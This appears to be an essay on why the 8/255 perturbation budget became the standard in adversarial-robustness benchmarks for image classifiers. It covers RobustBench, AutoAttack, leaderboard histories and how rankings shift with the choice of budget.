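The proof also requires a distance measure for which going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. The l-infinity and l2 norms meet this condition, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch (a block of altered pixels stuck onto a picture) does not.

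Finally, the factor of two holds at every budget. It relates 16/255 to 8/255 in the same way as 8/255 to 4/255, so it gives no reason to choose one budget over another. The theorem also inherits the assumption that the original label stays correct. If a change of eight levels really turns the cat into a dog, a detector that answers "dog" counts as broken, and the theorem then concerns a classifier and a detector that are both judged against the wrong label.

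## How benchmarks fixed the numbers in place

Nobody can check 8/255 the way a cryptographer can check a key length, by estimating how much work an attacker would need to break the key. Yet the limit has stayed in use longer than most of the networks and attacks that researchers have tested with it, partly because two results are comparable only if both used the same limit. Each new paper therefore had a reason to copy the limit used in earlier papers.

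### From a contest rule to a default setting

The values 0.3 and 8/255 were settings in one paper until Madry and colleagues ran contests in which other people's attacks had to stay within them. After that, researchers commonly tested new l-infinity attacks on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and on those trained with TRADES, a method that weighs accuracy and stability separately.

By 2021 these targets were no longer very useful for comparing attacks. According to *RobustBench*, the best attack on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network was ahead of the second best by only 0.03 percentage points, and the second was ahead of the third by 0.04. Some attacks may also have exploited quirks of those few networks, so a good result there no longer meant that an attack was strong in general.

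AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removed another source of disagreement, the attacker's settings. It runs four attacks in a row, and each one receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
2. The same search with a loss built from the gaps between the network's scores for different classes, which stays the same if someone multiplies all the scores by a constant.
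3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's answers and no gradients.

Nobody has to tune these attacks, so two teams that test the same network at the same budget should get nearly the same score.

The RobustBench leaderboard combined a standard attack with fixed budgets. It tests models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm, and on ImageNet at 4/255 in the l-infinity norm. In the sample code in *RobustBench*, the user specifies a dataset and a norm but no budget.

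For all these numbers, the designers relied on "thresholds ε established in the literature", chosen so that changes within the limit should not alter the true label of any ordinary image. They picked the two norms because, according to the RobustBench home page, these are the most studied settings. They did not argue separately for 8/255, 0.5 or 4/255.

This reason overstates how well the earlier papers justified their budgets. Mądry and colleagues gave no reason for 8/255, and Qin and colleagues arrived at 4/255 partly because 16/255 altered what a picture showed. The l2 budget was not settled either, since *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* had used 1.0 on CIFAR-10 in 2019. Spread evenly over the image, an l2 budget of 0.5 changes each value by about 2.3 levels, compared with the 8 allowed by the l-infinity budget. Bartoldson and colleagues also found CIFAR-10 images that no longer fit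 their label after changes within 8/255, which weakens the claim about labels.

*RobustBench* also calls robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and warns that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. This robustness is necessary only where the changes do not alter the correct label.

To keep the scores reliable, the designers barred networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, networks that make random choices while classifying, and networks that run an optimisation for each image they classify. These features often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. They said they would lift the restrictions once someone found a reliable standard test for these networks.

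### Seven years of scores at 8/255

Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD in 2017, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under AutoAttack in 2024. Mądry's network scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the gain with the same budget and attack is 29.7 points instead of 27.9.

In April 2026 the RobustBench leaderboard listed 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plus an ordinary network for comparison. The table gives the best entry from each year with a new record.

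| Year | Best known robust accuracy | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Yes |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Yes |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million generated images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million generated images |

Much of the gain came from data. The team that set the 2020 record also trained a network of the same design without extra images, and its robust accuracy was 57.14%, almost nine points below the record. By 2023 another team had reached 70.69% with that design by training on 50 million generated images. The budget stayed the same throughout, so the table can be read as progress in training.

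Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first in April 2026, but the leaderboard had no entries dated after 2024. The standstill may therefore reflect fewer submissions as much as slower research.

A fixed attack can still overestimate a network's robustness. The second-ranked entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. But a version of AutoAttack's PGD that approximates the gradient MeanSparse blocks lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Adding MeanSparse to another network gave 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the adapted attack.

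AutoAttack warns its user when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, because the gradients are then probably misleading. The designers added the warning after testing a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

### Earlier papers as the reason

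Later researchers have treated the numbers as given. In a 2026 paper on low-compute, single-step adversarial training, Teymourian and colleagues used 8/255 on five of their six datasets, "similar to all previous works". For TissueMNIST, a set of small grey images of kidney cells, they lowered the budget to 3/255 to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid accidentally altering the true label. They did not explain why they chose 3 rather than 2 or 4.

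The same worry should have applied to PathMNIST, another of their datasets, which contains small colour pictures of tissue from bowel-cancer patients. Teymourian and colleagues say that its classes lie closer together than those of CIFAR-10 and that its textures are finer. If so, a smaller change may be enough to turn one class into another, yet they kept the full 8/255. They also used 8/255, twice RobustBench's ImageNet budget, on a 100-class version of ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.

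In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Coenraad Mouton and colleagues applied two standard budgets to medical images. They asked whether networks that read these images rely on patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a tiny change can flip. They counted a pattern as robust if it still pointed to the right class after the worst change within ε, so the budget is part of the definition. One budget was ε = 4/255, which they called common for image data, citing RobustBench. But RobustBench uses 4/255 for large ImageNet photographs and 8/255 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size they used.

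They did repeat the experiment at 8/255, again citing RobustBench. Networks trained at the larger budget were slightly less accurate on ordinary images, but the main findings held. Networks trained on the fragile patterns alone did far better than chance at both budgets. Repeating the experiment defends the choice better than a citation does, because it shows that the conclusion does not depend on the number. Checking that either budget preserves the diagnosis would still require a radiologist or a pathologist to read the altered images.

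The biomedical paper relies on RobustBench for its budget, RobustBench relies on earlier papers, and for CIFAR-10 the first of those is a 2017 paper that gave no reason for its choice. After being repeated in this many papers, the number can look like a finding about images, although none of them tested it on the images in question.

### Two disputes about the limit

The budget also determines which attacks count. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini published a critique of DEEPSEC, a platform released that year that tested many attacks against many defences. *RobustBench* summarises his objections that DEEPSEC averaged over attacks instead of reporting the worst one, tested defences against kinds of perturbation they had not been trained for, and used excessively large perturbations.

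In the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues add that DEEPSEC contained incorrect implementations and that it tested defences with images made to fool undefended networks.

The objection to averaging accuracy across attacks applies at any budget. Suppose a defence keeps 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 0% against a tenth. Its average is 81%, but an attacker will use the tenth.

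A large perturbation can make a robustness test unfair or meaningless. A test at 25/255 is unfair if the designer claimed robustness only up to 8/255. A test is meaningless, whatever the designer claimed, if the change is so large that people would label the image differently. A fixed convention handles the first problem well because everyone can see when an attack exceeds the limit, but it handles the second only if the limit is small enough to preserve labels.

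In January 2025, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* criticised other researchers' attacks on a defence that classifies each image at several resolutions and combines the answers. According to the note, the attacks were unfair because a programming error had let some of their changes to the images exceed 8/255 by up to 20 times.

Twenty times 8/255 is 160 levels, more than an attacker needs to turn every picture into uniform grey, so an attack at the extreme end of that range would defeat any classifier. An attack that large doesn't show whether the defence holds at 8/255, and the error doesn't show that it does. Testing that requires a correct attack within the limit.

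Both sides could settle the matter by measuring the altered images, without agreeing on why the limit was 8. The leaderboard notes even small differences from this limit, with footnotes on seven CIFAR-10 entries whose budget was 0.031, about a tenth of a pixel level below 8/255.

### What another number would change

If RobustBench had chosen 6/255, every score would be higher, and at 12/255 every score would be lower. Some networks would also change rank, which matters more than the shift in scores.

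In Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, which compared max-margin training with training at fixed budgets, the ranking of the networks depended on the test budget. Among the four networks that had learned anything useful, the one trained at 16/255 was the worst when tested at 8/255, 0.4 points behind the one trained at 8/255. When tested at 16/255, it was the best, more than ten points ahead of that same network. If accuracy fell in a straight line between the two budgets, these two networks would switch order at about 8.3/255, and a benchmark at 9/255 would have ranked the network trained at 16/255 above the one trained at 8/255.

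TRADES and max-margin training also switched ranks between 8/255 and 16/255, but that evidence is weaker. The max-margin network led by only 0.7 points at 16/255. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a max-margin network with the same accuracy on ordinary images scores 41.44% at 8/255, almost six points below the 47.2% that Ding and colleagues measured. The leaderboard score for TRADES is close to their measurement. A stronger attack at 16/255 might therefore remove the reversal.

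The largest known reversal in ranking is on MNIST. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the network trained with PGD at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at that budget, and Binary-ABS had 77%. At 0.4, the PGD network had 7% and Binary-ABS had 60%. People often see a different digit at 0.4, so the higher score there doesn't mean Binary-ABS recognizes digits better.

The eighth-ranked entry on the leaderboard, a combination of several networks, classifies 95.23% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leader. At 8/255 the leader is ahead by 73.71% to 68.06%, so their order must reverse at some smaller budget. If both accuracies fell linearly as the budget grew, they would cross at about 1.7/255. Real curves are not straight, so the crossing could be some way from there.

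The leaderboard measures accuracy only at 0 and 8/255, so readers cannot tell from it which network is more accurate at budgets in between. Those budgets may matter most for an attacker whose changes must be invisible, since Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed changes of one or two levels.

Leading networks may keep the same ranking at budgets a little above 8/255, because most of them were trained for that limit with similar recipes. The clear reversal in Ding and colleagues' data involved networks trained for different budgets. The ranking may not hold at 16/255, so it would need to be tested there.

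### What the fixed number gained and cost

The shared limit has exposed many weak defences. Besides the one that fell from 52.4% to 7.40%, four published networks on the leaderboard, two of them from major conferences, keep between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because the limit was shared, their designers could not object that the attack had used an unfair budget. *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack lowered the published figure for almost every network that AutoAttack's designers tested.

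In the same paper, networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on pictures from other sources and on images damaged by noise, blur and similar faults. But these networks often had higher ordinary accuracy too, so part of the pattern could be because they were better in general. The comparison also leaves out other kinds of deliberate attack, such as the l1-based one that defeated the robust MNIST network.

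However, a single score rewards networks for fitting a single radius. RobustBench tests networks under the threat model they trained for, which is fair to their designers but gives them no credit for robustness under other threat models. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* aims at 16/255, yet its better network is listed on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard only by its 58.04% at 8/255, in 39th place. The leaderboard's designers acknowledge that some teams pursue other goals, such as small networks, training that takes little compute, or a separate margin for each image, and describe these in footnotes.

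The leaderboard also gives no extra credit for a proof of robustness. The CIFAR-10 network in 92nd place was trained with the certified method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and 32.64% under AutoAttack. A proof covers 32.24% of the test images, so a stronger attack could lower its score by at most 0.4 percentage points. The network ranked just above it scores 34.22% under attack but has no proof, so a stronger attack could still put it below the certified one.

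The network that Teymourian and colleagues found to resist only particular step lengths is an extreme case of fitting one radius. To fix this, they vary the attack by drawing a random step for each value in the image, between zero and a maximum that depends on how sharply the loss curves. On PathMNIST, removing the part that sets this maximum lowered accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

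They also found that methods developed on the usual benchmarks can fail elsewhere at the same budget. N-FGSM and AAER, two earlier single-step methods, do well on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST at 8/255, their accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.90% and 1.89%, compared with 35.54% for the new method. The researchers designed the new method themselves, and they ran the older ones with the settings their inventors recommended. But they also searched for settings that would make the older methods work on PathMNIST, and found none that avoided a large loss on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

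### Reporting more than one score

Dong and colleagues replaced the single score with accuracy curves for eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models under 15 attacks. For most attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded on each image. The accuracy at any budget is the share of images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation and whose smallest successful ε exceeds that budget, so one search per image gives the whole curve.

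The FGSM search tested a series of budgets, then narrowed the range by repeated halving. Testing a series first matters for networks that resist only one step length. If FGSM fools such a network at 2/255 but fails at 6/255, a search that starts at 6/255 will try only larger budgets and miss the weakness at 2/255.

Iterative attacks make the curves slow to compute. Narrowing a range of 32 levels to a quarter of a level takes seven halvings, and at 20 steps each that is 140 steps per image for one attack. Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack was still lowering accuracy when it stopped. Twenty steps can be too few. Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000 to break one defence.

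A curve of accuracy against perturbation size shows where a network stops being robust, but it does not rank two networks whose curves cross. Averaging over the curve does rank them, though someone must choose the largest perturbation to include. Bouniot and colleagues chose limits of 16 and 30 levels by looking at images, so the ranking still depends on a conventional budget.

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for the l-infinity and l2 norms. When its designers counted entries for their paper, the CIFAR-10 l-infinity board had 63 and the l2 board had 18. The norm also affects which images fail. Robust networks did markedly worse on deer than on other classes under l-infinity attacks, but not under l2 attacks.

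The designers listed a combined test as a possible extension, which would count an image as correct only if the network withstood both attacks. This test would need a budget for each norm, and the relative sizes of the budgets would determine which attack caused more errors. Laidlaw and colleagues' method of matching attacks by how visible people find them would justify the choice of sizes, but only for the kind of pictures they showed people.

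**Unforeseen attacks.** Gilmer and colleagues wanted to test networks on kinds of change held out from training, and *RobustBench* lists a broad set of such changes as another possible extension. This would penalise a network that is robust only to the perturbations it was trained on. But once a leaderboard publishes the changes, designers can train on them, so the organisers would have to keep some secret or replace them regularly. Each kind of change also needs its own limit, since a strong enough blur or rotation can alter the correct label, just as a large ε can.

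Bartoldson and colleagues proposed leaving out the 727 test images that AutoAttack had made invalid, which raised their own network's score to 79.49%. Applying this rule to a leaderboard would favour their network, because a rival may have classified some of those images correctly.

The third-ranked network, for example, classifies 7,159 of the 10,000 images correctly under attack. If it fails on all 727 of the removed images, it scores 77.2% on the shortened test and trails the leader by 2.3 points. If it withstands the attack on 300 of them, it scores 74.0% and trails by 5.5 points. On the full test the gap is 2.1 points.

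The 300 correct answers could all be valid, because AutoAttack alters each image differently for each network. Its attack on one network turned a horse into a dog, but its attack on another may leave the horse recognisable. A fair correction would therefore need new human labels for every network on the leaderboard.
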